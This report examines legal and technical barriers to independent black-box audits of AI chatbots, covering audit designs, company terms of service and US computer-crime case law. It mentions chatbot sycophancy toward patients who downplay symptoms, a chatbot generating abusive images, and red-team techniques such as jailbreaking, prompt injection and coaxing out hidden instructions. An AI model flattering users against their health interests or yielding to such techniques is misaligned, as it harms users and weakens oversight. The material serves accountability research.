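# Legal and technical barriers to independent black-box audits of deployed AI

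## What is an outside audit of an AI product, and what stands in its way?

A black-box audit tests a system using only its inputs and outputs, without access to its code, its learned parameters (the "weights") or its maker's internal records. The auditor asks the system a question, records the answer, changes one thing about the question or about the person who seems to be asking, and asks again. An outside or independent auditor is a researcher, journalist or watchdog whom the maker neither hired nor chose.

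Outside groups now regularly test chatbots in this way. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group asked seven AI products real voters' questions on behalf of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It found that 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to an NPR report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims.

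OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the voting findings. According to NPR, Anthropic objected that some safeguards of its chatbot Claude may have been inactive because part of the test ran through the company's API, the programming interface through which developers send requests to a model, usually for a fee. The nonprofit answered that the web version gave comparable results. The dispute concerns the difference between a model and the product people use, which matters for every audit of this kind.

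### The model and the product

A model is the trained network that turns text into more text. A deployed product is the model together with everything the company has wrapped around it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, split the path from question to reply into nine layers:

| Layer | What happens in a chat product | What an outside tester can do about it |
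|---|---|---|
| Input handling | The interface takes in the typed text and may preprocess it | Send identical plain text every time |
| Account and routing | Subscription, trial groups and feature switches can decide which version answers | Keep the subscription constant and rotate accounts; undisclosed trial groups remain possible |
| User context | The product adds custom instructions, memory and earlier conversation | Switch these off and start fresh |
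| Hidden instructions | The company's standing orders (the "system prompt") go in ahead of the user's text | Approximate them from circulating copies, which may be incomplete or stale |
| Generation settings | The company sets the randomness and the amount of reasoning | Vary them through the API, where it exposes them |
| Serving system | Servers queue, batch and cache requests | Send requests at the same moment; lower-level differences stay invisible |
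| Model weights | The network produces the reply | Match the closest documented model name; the exact version stays unknown |
| Tools | The product may run a web search or another program | Disable them where the product allows it |
| Output processing | The product formats the reply, adds citations and may filter it | Strip the formatting; earlier filtering remains possible |

Some of these layers act without the user asking. ChatGPT has a health mode, ChatGPT Health, that switches on when the software detects a personal health question, and it can draw on medical records if the user has connected them. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) selected the mode by hand for 50 patient questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about somebody else's health. The API has no equivalent mode, and a model with the same name can answer differently through the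 API than in the chat window.

Hidden instructions can themselves be a source of bias. Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, concluded that any audit has to take them into account because they influence how fairly a model treats different groups. Neumann and Singh, in *Caught in the Cascade*, criticize auditors more broadly for examining either the bare model or the finished application and missing the "middle layers" between the two. Testing the finished product catches the combined effect of all the layers, but usually can't show which of them caused a bad answer.

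### Why outsiders test without asking

The method is much older than chatbots. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Social scientists later sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the responses. The researchers didn't warn the landlords or employers, because a warning would have spoiled the test.

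Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed doing the same to internet platforms. They were frank about the ethical oddity of it: audit studies deceive people, waste the time of the innocent along with the guilty, and dispense with informed consent. Scholars have tolerated this because the evidence matters so much. One early online test, which the Columbia Law Review note *Testing the Limits of the First Amendment* describes, used twenty invented Airbnb profiles to send rental requests to about 6,400 hosts. The requests differed only in the guest's name, and those under names more common among African Americans were 16% less likely to succeed. (Strictly speaking, that study caught the hosts discriminating and not Airbnb's software.)

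The housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was and had no interest in any particular landlord, whereas an audit of a search engine or a chatbot names one company, often a very large one, that has something to lose. Sandvig and colleagues therefore thought that such audits "must have an inherently oppositional character" and that companies would fight them, especially if they were guilty. If an audit needs the company's permission, the company can refuse. If the company knows which accounts belong to the auditors, it can also show those accounts better results than it shows other users, a risk that Consumer Reports, the US consumer-testing organization, raised in a 2022 paper on algorithm audits.

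A commissioned auditor works with the company's permission and may see code and data that outsiders can't. But the client pays for the audit and, unless a law requires otherwise, also chooses the product, the question and how much information to share, and need not publish the result. Consumer Reports gives the example of HireVue, whose software scored job applicants from video interviews. After widespread criticism, HireVue hired an auditing firm, which examined one narrow hiring test rather than the whole process of evaluating candidates. HireVue's press release presented the audit as a success. The public had been asking a broader question than the one HireVue gave the auditors, but nothing in this example shows that the auditors did their work badly.

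### Five audit designs

Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit a platform, and Consumer Reports built its own list on theirs.

In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm itself, so it is not a black-box audit. The precedent is SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, which favored the airline's own flights until US regulators required booking systems in 1984 to disclose how they ranked results. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that code audits would work well for internet platforms, because companies guard their code, publishing it would help spammers, and expert programmers disagreed in public about what even the disclosed part of Reddit's ranking code did. For a chatbot, the equivalent is access to the weights and the hidden instructions, but the weights are billions of numbers, which are harder to read than code.

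A noninvasive user audit collects what ordinary users saw, through surveys or records they agree to share, without disturbing the platform. People misremember what they saw, and causes are hard to establish because the researcher doesn't control who saw what. Chatbot users can share saved conversations instead of relying on memory, but this raises privacy problems because many of the conversations most worth studying are about health or money.

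In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated requests and records what comes back, without trying to pass for a user. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted Netflix's 76,897 micro-genres of film this way. With a chatbot, the script sends a fixed list of prompts through the API or the chat window and stores the replies.

In a sock-puppet audit, programs pose as real users through false accounts or browser profiles that are alike except for the trait under study, so a difference in treatment suggests that the trait caused it. A chatbot puppet needs a more detailed identity than the Airbnb ones did. Besides a name, it may need a location, a conversation history and a stored memory, and it has to stay in character over several turns.

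A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with people, paid or volunteer, who carry out assigned tasks. Sandvig and colleagues liked this design best, partly because they thought US law in 2014 probably prohibited using a program to act like a user but probably allowed hiring a person to do the same tasks, a distinction they found absurd. Recruits can type set prompts into their own chatbot accounts. This tests every layer of the real product, but the recruits' histories and settings also differ.

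Sock puppets give the researcher the most control over what varies, but they and scraping are the designs most likely to break a platform's rules. Asking users what they saw is legally much safer but provides much weaker evidence.

### A health-chatbot audit that stalled

*Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attempt at something close to a sock-puppet audit of chatbots that people consult about their health. The researchers wanted to know whether different users get different answers, and in particular whether the chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to side with a user's stated view when they should correct it. This could be especially dangerous for a patient who wants to hear that a symptom is nothing. The researchers also noted that OpenAI created HealthBench, a well-known test of health conversations that is used to grade OpenAI's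 own models.

They built simulated users who differed in location, browsing context, expressed beliefs and the social circumstances that affect health. They then adapted questionnaires that measure attitudes, including the Vaccination Attitudes Examination scale, into conversations of several turns. They had in mind cases such as a patient who keeps playing down chest pain or a parent who wants approval for refusing a vaccine. They ran into five barriers.

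Chatbots gave every user much the same answer to plain factual questions, perhaps because they fall back on standard safety wording for common medical topics. This sameness could be misleading, since flattery may build up only as a conversation goes on. A questionnaire that measures human attitudes also isn't designed to reveal differences in a machine's behavior.

The researchers had to simulate users without knowing which signals the chatbots used. These might have included cookies, account history, memory, device type, subscription tier and location inferred from the IP address. The researchers also could not always reset a session to a clean state. If two simulated patients got different advice, the cause might be personalization, chance, a safety filter or some hidden grouping of users.

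Terms of service (the contract a company sets for the use of its product), limits on the number of requests, and bot-detection software all hindered large-scale testing in the browser. Testing through the API was easier to standardize but might leave out the personalization the auditors wanted to study.

Criteria for evaluating an AI product's answers are hard to set, because an answer can be factually correct and still reassure someone who urgently needs to go to a hospital. Human reviewers can catch this, but it is hard to get them to grade consistently. A second AI model can grade thousands of answers, but it may share the first model's bias toward agreeable replies.

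Companies change the models, hidden instructions and filters in their AI products without notice, and often without a version number that outsiders can cite. A product that gives a harmful answer today may not give it tomorrow, and nobody can then repeat the test.

The paper reports obstacles and contains no measured results on the chatbots. It doesn't give the products tested, the number of prompts, or any rates of sycophancy. The abstract states that stable factual answers "masked sycophancy emerging over multi-turn conversation", but the body says only that sycophancy *may* emerge that way, and the weaker claim is safer to rely on. The paper is good evidence of the obstacles one team met, but it doesn't show whether health chatbots treat people differently.

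Some researchers managed to test AI products despite these obstacles. Wang and colleagues ran automated tests on three companies' chat interfaces between March and May 2026, using eleven accounts and a deliberately slow pace. Pu and colleagues gathered 426 replies from ChatGPT's own interface. To get a clean comparison, both teams kept memory and personal history out of their tests as far as they could, whereas Gorijavolu and colleagues wanted to study them.

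A change in the law could remove only some of the five barriers. Designing questions and grading answers would be just as hard for a company's own staff. Auditors are uncertain about user signals and versions because of what companies choose not to disclose. Only the restrictions on large-scale browser testing are a matter of permission, and those restrictions involve several separate issues.

### Contract, statute and technical control

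A researcher who uses a script to open 500 conversations in a chatbot's web page breaches a contract if the terms of service forbid automated use. The company wrote that contract, and the researcher accepted it when opening the account. Many companies' terms restrict automation, and some platforms' terms also forbid false accounts, which rules out sock puppets.

Statutes apply whether or not an auditor has accepted a product's terms of service. The two that matter most in the United States are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which forbids access to a computer without authorization, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Gorijavolu and colleagues hardly discuss either. Consumer Reports adds state computer-crime laws and trespass to chattels, an old judge-made rule against interfering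 with other people's property that some website owners have used against scrapers.

A technical control is software that operates regardless of anyone's legal rights. A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given period. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Device fingerprinting recognizes a computer by the characteristics of its browser and hardware. Any of these can block a tester who has broken no rule, and a script that breaches the terms may run for months without triggering them if it is slow enough.

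The three kinds of barrier interact. Getting past a CAPTCHA may violate Section 1201, and courts have had to decide whether breaking a website's terms also violates the CFAA. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case that researchers brought, a federal judge held in 2020 that breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA.

The penalties a researcher risks also vary. In a civil case, the company sues and must show that its claim is more likely true than not. It can win money or an injunction, which is a court order to stop. In a criminal case, the government prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can seek a fine or prison. Breach of contract is only a civil matter, but the CFAA allows both kinds of case, which partly explains why researchers fear it. Sandvig and colleagues cite Andrew Auernheimer, who was sentenced in 2013 to three and a half years in prison after sending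 ordinary web requests to AT&T's public website. An appeals court threw out the conviction the next year because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state.

A company can disable a researcher's account immediately, without going to court. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers, which effectively halted the research, according to Consumer Reports. A lawsuit at least lets the researcher argue that the test was lawful, if someone can pay for the lawyers.

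## What do the terms of AI products forbid auditors to do?

AI companies offer the same models under one contract for people who use the app or website and another for developers and businesses who pay for the API. A usage policy, which lists banned requests and conduct, usually applies to both groups. An auditor who tests a model through both the app and the API therefore has to follow both contracts as well as any usage policy.

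The main document for ordinary ChatGPT users is OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, 2026. Claude's users accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025. The chatbot Grok comes from SpaceXSI, the name xAI's website now uses. Its users accept the company's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated October 27, 2026, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, 2026, which also binds developers and businesses. Meta's AI products are covered by separate Meta AI Terms as well as the company's general terms, according to the *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms.

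The contract that applies can also depend on where people use the product. Common Sense Media, a US children's media organization, tested Grok's mobile app, its website and the @grok account on the social network X for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Under SpaceXSI's current terms, its own contract covers the app and website, while X's covers the @grok account. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, said that X's terms "will stifle independent research", according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. The X terms that took effect in January 2026 kept earlier penalties for scraping.

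### Which audit steps the rules catch

The table shows how the consumer rules for three chatbots apply to ordinary steps in an audit. "Probably" and "unclear" mark rules that can be read in more than one way.

| Audit step | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a script in the chat window and save the replies | Forbidden | Forbidden without explicit permission | Forbidden without authorization |
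| Spread prompts over several accounts to get past a message limit | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, as bypassing "protective measures" | Forbidden |
| Register a simulated user under an invented name | Forbidden: details must be accurate | Forbidden: details must be correct | Forbidden: details must be accurate |
| Coax out the hidden instructions | Probably forbidden, as discovering "underlying components" | Unclear | Forbidden where it takes prompt injection |
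| Reword a dangerous request until the chatbot complies | Forbidden, as bypassing safety measures | Probably forbidden | Forbidden without official red-team status or written consent |
| Train a model on the replies | Forbidden if the model competes with OpenAI | Forbidden for competing products, perhaps for any AI model | Forbidden if the model competes with SpaceXSI |
| Publish the replies | Users own them; a separate publication policy applies | No express ban, but a clause on "reputational harms" | May require permission |

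The ban on scripts matters most, because any sizable audit needs automation. None of the three companies sets a minimum number of queries, so a script that sends 50 questions breaks the rule, as does one that harvests millions of replies. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a similar clause in Meta's general terms, which forbids automated access to Meta's products without prior permission, whether or not the visitor has logged in.

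Volunteers who type prompts by hand avoid the ban on scripts, but a crowdsourced audit can still break other clauses. Volunteers who install a browser extension that saves the AI's replies are extracting output automatically. Those who lend their accounts to the researchers break all three companies' rules against account sharing. Anthropic also forbids helping another person do anything on its list of banned activities, which could cover the programmer who wrote the extension.

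Companies allow automation through the API. Anthropic exempts customers with an API key from its ban on bots, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* permit customers to extract data only as the APIs allow. An auditor therefore has permission to run large-scale tests on the model, but not on the product built around it. In the dispute over the midterm voting test, Anthropic objected to the use of the API, yet its consumer terms forbid anyone to run the same test by script on the web version unless Anthropic agrees.

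Meta's API terms of July 8, 2026, archived by ConductAtlas, forbid customers to use the service on behalf of any third party or to extract data beyond what the terms expressly allow. Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, tested chatbots for a nonprofit before the midterms. A firm that did similar work through Meta's API could violate the ban on third-party use.

Rules against false identities may restrict some tests with simulated users. An adult who registers as a 14-year-old to test a child-safety filter has given false account details. A tester who uses an honest account but poses as a patient by typing "I'm 62 and my chest hurts" may not be breaking any rule. Anthropic forbids using Claude "to deceive any person", and a chatbot isn't a person. SpaceXSI forbids "materially misrepresenting" identities or other information. That ban appears in a list that otherwise deals with forgery and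 fabrication, but a strict reader could apply it to the imaginary patient. The registration clauses don't limit how many accounts one person may open under a real name.

### Hidden instructions and hostile prompts

Auditors have good reason to want a chatbot's hidden instructions, which can bias its answers. But OpenAI forbids attempts to "discover the source code or underlying components" of its services, including models, algorithms and systems. On the broadest reading, this covers any audit that tries to work out how ChatGPT decides what to tell whom. A narrower reading would allow a test that only records what users receive, but would forbid tricking the chatbot into reciting its instructions. OpenAI makes an exception where the law prohibits the restriction. Anthropic's clause is narrower. It bans reverse engineering the service or reducing it to "human-readable form", the usual wording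 for software code.

Many safety tests are deliberately hostile. The tester asks for something dangerous, gets a refusal, and tries again with a cover story or in another language. SpaceXSI bans jailbreaking (using prompts to get a model past its safeguards), prompt injection (slipping in text that overrides the model's instructions), and "adversarial prompting", which its policy doesn't define. That last term could cover many kinds of test, including one for sycophancy in which the tester plays a patient and argues with sound medical advice for ten turns to see whether the chatbot gives in.

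SpaceXSI's policy has the clearest written exception for testing. People may circumvent safeguards if they have the company's written consent or belong to an official "Red Team", a group the company authorizes to attack its own system. This does little for independent auditors, because the company can refuse them or choose testers it expects to be lenient.

Asking a chatbot ordinary questions is less likely to conflict with these terms. Full Fact, for example, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and did not have to get past any safeguard to do so. The clauses most restrict tests of whether a safeguard works, which are also the tests that members of the public can least easily do themselves.

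### Using and publishing the replies

An audit can produce thousands of replies, too many to grade by hand, so researchers may train a small classifier to sort them into safe and unsafe. OpenAI's business terms let customers train such a classifier on replies, as long as they don't distribute it or sell access to it. The team can then grade its own results, but it can't give other researchers the classifier to check them. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, also updated October 27, cover Grok's API and forbid training any AI system on the replies unless the customer's order form permits it.

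None of the three consumer contracts explicitly bans publishing test results. OpenAI assigns users whatever rights it has in the replies. Anthropic does the same, but only "subject to your compliance with our Terms", so an auditor who used a forbidden script may not get those rights. Anthropic also forbids conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". It could apply this clause to a damaging report, although the clause is in a list of rules about accessing and using the service, and publishing a report is neither access nor use.

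SpaceXSI's terms come closest to controlling what researchers publish. One sentence requires permission from anyone "using Output or SpaceXSI's name, logos, trademarks, or other brand elements". Read literally, it requires researchers to get SpaceXSI's permission before quoting Grok. The sentence also cites the company's brand guidelines, so it may only be meant to control use of the brand. A university's lawyers would still have to decide which reading to rely on.

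### Why companies want these rules

The most obvious reason for restricting use is to prevent misuse. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes how people used Grok to produce at least 20,000 abusive images in a few weeks from December 25, 2025. xAI said it would suspend users who did this, and a company needs a rule on which to base such suspensions. SpaceXSI's policy now forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons". But a researcher who wants to know how often Grok still complies with such requests has to make them, and so break the rule.

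Companies also want to stop rivals from copying their models. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on a large collection of a better model's answers. SpaceXSI bans scraping and distilling in the same line of its policy. Scripts also take up computing capacity, and SpaceXSI reserves the right to limit request rates "to accommodate system resources or usage needs".

Privacy is a stronger reason to restrict scraping on social media than to restrict audits of private chatbots, because a scraper collects strangers' posts, whereas an auditor collects answers to their own questions. Privacy is somewhat more relevant to audits of the @grok account, where other people's exchanges with the chatbot are public.

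These reasons justify limits on volume and on how people use the replies, but they are weaker grounds for banning every script. The 426 ChatGPT replies that Pu and colleagues collected would be of little use for building a rival model, and a script that sends one question a minute puts little load on the servers. However, companies can't easily tell why a stranger is sending requests. The first few hundred requests of an audit may look much like the start of a distillation campaign, and a jailbreak attempt looks the same whether an auditor or an attacker sends it.

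### How users become bound

A contract needs agreement from both sides. Lawyers distinguish "clickwrap", where the user accepts the terms by pressing a button or ticking a box, from "browsewrap", where a notice or link on the page tells visitors that using the site counts as acceptance. US courts usually enforce clickwrap, but they enforce browsewrap only if the visitor knew of the terms or the page made them hard to miss. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to hold people to license terms they would have seen only by scrolling past the download button. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), another federal appeals court held that a link on every page of a shop's website was not enough by itself to bind a customer.

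AI companies try to bind users to their terms whether or not they click to accept them. Meta's API terms bind a customer who clicks to accept them or uses any part of the service, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all treat use of the service as agreement. An auditor who opened an account and clicked to accept the terms has little room to argue that they don't apply. SpaceXSI also lets people use its service without logging in where that option is available, and in those cases the company would have to rely on the user having had notice of the terms. But an auditor who studied the terms while planning the test can hardly claim not to have known about them.

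Companies can also change the contract during a study. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users, and other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. Anthropic and SpaceXSI treat continued use after a change as acceptance. A team that tested Grok from July to November 2026 would have started under one usage policy and finished under another, and the consumer terms would also have changed in October.

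### What a company can do without going to court

A company's quickest remedy is to close the account. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend users who break its terms or whose use could cause "risk or harm" to the company or anyone else. Anthropic may suspend access at any time without notice. SpaceXSI may end access for any reason, or for none where the law permits, although its European terms require a "reasonable and valid basis". SpaceXSI also bars anyone it has removed before, so a suspended researcher isn't allowed to sign up again.

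If SpaceXSI reasonably believes that a business customer using its API has broken its rules, it may slow or block particular prompts and replies without prior notice. An auditor who doesn't know about the block could record it as a refusal by the model. Before fully suspending a customer, SpaceXSI normally allows at least two business days to fix the problem, except in urgent cases or after repeated serious violations.

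AI companies may also train their next models on an auditor's hostile prompts. Anthropic lets users opt out of training on their conversations, but the opt-out doesn't cover conversations that the company flags for safety review. An auditor's most dangerous questions are the most likely to be flagged. If Anthropic trains on them, a later test with the same questions may show only that the model has learned those questions.

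A researcher who loses an account can appeal to the company. OpenAI requires most disputes with US users to go to private arbitration, unless the user opted out within 30 days of opening the account. The requirement doesn't cover requests for a court order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services", so OpenAI can ask a judge to stop a researcher from scraping. A researcher who wants the account back must usually go to an arbitrator or a small claims court.

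The financial terms also favor the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI each cap their liability to a user at $100 or roughly what the user has paid, whichever is greater. Anthropic requires users to cover its losses and reasonable legal fees from any breach or alleged breach of its terms. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organizations, and only for third-party claims. Its requirement would cover a university that holds the account, but probably not a freelance journalist using a personal account.

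### Suspended researchers

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that the terms of popular systems, including those of the first six companies, prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in AI models, such as work on jailbreaks. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their usage policies. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

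"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) reports known account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many suspensions there were or what caused them.

The paper does describe one case, involving Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, had investigated with Gary Marcus whether the generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, so opening a new account was not easy. Its terms at the time stated that if a user knowingly infringed someone else's intellectual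 property and this cost Midjourney money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Suspensions can also affect researchers who keep their accounts. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers waited to see what others could do without being penalized, and that some had reason to choose milder tests, such as testing text instead of more disturbing images. Losing an account could also end a researcher's unrelated projects. Much of the research had focused on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and test on their own computers without risking an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax.

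This part of the evidence comes from informal talks among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that it leaves out people whom the rules deterred from starting a study. It doesn't show how common suspensions were, and it may understate how many studies never happened.

Some companies already promised not to pursue good-faith researchers, but mostly for traditional security work such as finding ways into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to protect researchers from lawsuits and suspensions. After OpenAI read a draft of their paper, it extended its promise to "academic model safety research", a scope they still considered ambiguous.

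### Changes since 2024

OpenAI's 2026 consumer terms still forbid automated extraction and explain how suspended users can appeal. Its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban and also prohibit "manifestly unfounded" appeals. The 2024 survey found no appeals process at Anthropic, but the company's 2025 terms refer users to instructions for challenging a suspension. Anthropic's ban on scraping is worded the same as in an earlier version of its terms.

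The Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* (2026) reports that Meta cut the list of forbidden activities in its global Meta AI Terms from 14 to eight. This did little for auditors, because the six deleted items concerned activities such as predictive policing and building facial-recognition databases. Meta then rewrote parts of its general terms on July 29, 2026, and added requirements for automated data collection, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

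xAI was not in the 2024 survey. An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* let people circumvent safeguards if they had the company's "official blessing". The current version requires "official written consent", which gives an approved tester something to show if the company later objects. An auditor who would rather not tell SpaceXSI about the test in advance is no better off.

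## Is an audit that breaks the terms a computer crime?

Breaching a company's terms is now unlikely to be a crime on its own. Some US courts used to treat it as unauthorized access to the company's computers, which is a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In 2001 the federal appeals court in Boston held that breaching a confidentiality agreement could be enough, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that breaking the rules for using a database could be too. Five later cases have narrowed the law. The auditors most at risk are those who continue after the company has personally told them to stop.

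### The words of the statute

The sentence of the CFAA that matters most to auditors begins with "whoever". It covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information from a "protected computer". That term includes practically any computer connected to the internet, according to the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), so it includes the servers behind every chatbot. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.)

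The sentence describes two offenses. People act "without authorization" when they enter a computer without permission, as a stranger does with a stolen password. They "exceed authorized access" when they enter with permission but obtain information they aren't entitled to, as a hospital clerk might by breaking into the payroll files. Congress defined the second phrase but not the first, and it didn't settle whether a contract can limit a person's authorization, which is the question most of the litigation has been about.

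A company can also sue under the CFAA if the access cost it at least $5,000 within a year. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit counted the hours that Facebook's employees had spent investigating an intruder toward that amount. In 2021 the Supreme Court took a stricter view, describing the losses that count as "technological harms", such as corrupted files. A slow audit causes no such harm, so a company might find it hard to sue an auditor even if the access was unauthorized. This is an inference, since none of the five cases was decided on that point.

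### A letter that ended permission: Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 friends. Users who clicked "Yes, I do!" let Power post the promotion through their Facebook accounts, which led to more than 60,000 emails. On December 1 Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter. Facebook also blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

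The Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), better known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, held that Power's access to Facebook became unauthorized once Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Until then, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough. Power's own emails showed that it knew it lacked authorization after the letter. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and then walks into the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank throws that person out and bans them from returning, they need the bank's permission as well as the friend's to get to the box.

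The court drew two rules from its earlier cases. Breaking a website's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. But a person who has no permission, or whose permission the owner has explicitly revoked, can violate it, and "technological gamesmanship or the enlisting of a third party" is no excuse. An audit team that receives a letter revoking its permission therefore can't get around the revocation by changing its IP address or handing the script to a colleague.

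Getting around an IP block isn't enough by itself to make access a computer crime. The court noted that a blocked user may never learn of the block, or may think a roommate caused it. It did not decide what happens if the terms say that permission ends automatically when a user breaks a rule.

The court held Power's chief executive, Steven Vachani, personally liable because he had directed the campaign. But it threw out an award of more than $3 million and told the trial judge to count only the damage done after the letter.

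### Fake job seekers: Sandvig v. Barr

In the second case, Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper had proposed audits of internet platforms, sued the government in 2016 with three other academics and a journalism nonprofit. They asked the court to declare that prosecuting them for their research would be unconstitutional. By 2020 the only remaining claim was the free-speech claim of Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, two computer scientists at Northeastern University.

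Wilson and Mislove wanted to know whether hiring websites rank candidates differently by race, gender or age. They planned to post fake job seeker profiles and fake jobs, then compare how the sites ranked the candidates. To avoid misleading real people, they would state in each profile and job posting that it wasn't real. They named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as possible targets and admitted that the plan would break rules against false information or fake accounts.

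The government argued that nobody was likely to prosecute the researchers. But the head of the Justice Department's computer-crime section testified that such a prosecution was not "impossible", although he didn't expect one. Mislove, one of the researchers, testified that he worried about the risk to his students. The judge decided that the threat was real enough for the case to go ahead.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) "does not criminalize mere terms-of-service violations on consumer websites". The court reasoned that terms are long and change often, so they give people poor warning of what is criminal, and that enforcing them as criminal law would let website owners decide what is a crime. Because the plaintiffs' planned research wasn't a crime under the CFAA, the court dismissed the case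 as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protects audits.

This ruling most closely addresses sock-puppet audits, but a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. If another court read the CFAA more broadly, researchers would have to argue the constitutional question from the beginning.

### Gates up or down: Van Buren v. United States

A year later, the Supreme Court considered the phrase "exceeds authorized access" in the case of Van Buren, a police sergeant who had looked up a license plate in a law-enforcement database in exchange for money. He had a valid login but was allowed to use it only for police work.

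The Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three on June 3, 2021. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, people exceed their authorized access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, "such as files, folders or databases". Van Buren was entitled to access the information he looked up, although he did so for a bad reason. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area inside it. The majority warned that a broader reading would make criminals of millions of people who break the rules for using a computer.

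This helps auditors nationwide. A ChatGPT subscriber is allowed to see ChatGPT's replies, and wanting them for an exposé doesn't make that access unauthorized.

The Court didn't settle what counts as a gate, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, although Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the majority cited five times, had urged it to recognize only technical limits. One footnote mentions limits in "contracts or policies" as a possibility. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that footnote "a bit odd" because most of the opinion points toward technical barriers. It relayed Kerr's suggestion that the majority may have needed the footnote to keep six votes. In support of the technical reading, an analysis in Lawfare pointed to the next footnote, which suggests that the test may rest on authentication, such as a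 username and password check.

The two readings would give different answers if a company's terms banned all journalists from opening accounts. A journalist who signed up through the ordinary form would have passed through an open gate under the technical reading, but bypassed a closed one under the contractual reading. A ban on scripts is harder to describe as a gate under either reading, because it limits how customers use a service they are allowed to enter.

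### Pages open to everyone: hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their workforces. LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter, as Facebook had done to Power. hiQ asked a court to stop LinkedIn from blocking it while the case went on, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ twice, the second time in April 2022 after the Supreme Court had told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*.

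The judges sorted computers into those open to the public, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. Anyone with a web browser can view public LinkedIn profiles, so LinkedIn had put up no gate in the sense used in *Van Buren*. Congress had compared hacking to "breaking and entering", which doesn't fit pages that anyone may view. LinkedIn's letter banned one visitor from pages open to everyone else, so defying it probably doesn't violate the CFAA. Power Ventures, by contrast, had lost because Facebook kept its data behind a password.

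The Ninth Circuit's decision in hiQ v. LinkedIn is weaker than people often assume. The court found only that hiQ had raised a "serious question", which was all it needed to do at the preliminary injunction stage. The court also left LinkedIn free to use software against bots, and listed other claims that a scraped company might bring, including trespass to chattels, copyright infringement and breach of contract.

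LinkedIn won against hiQ on breach of contract. In November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in December when the two companies agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

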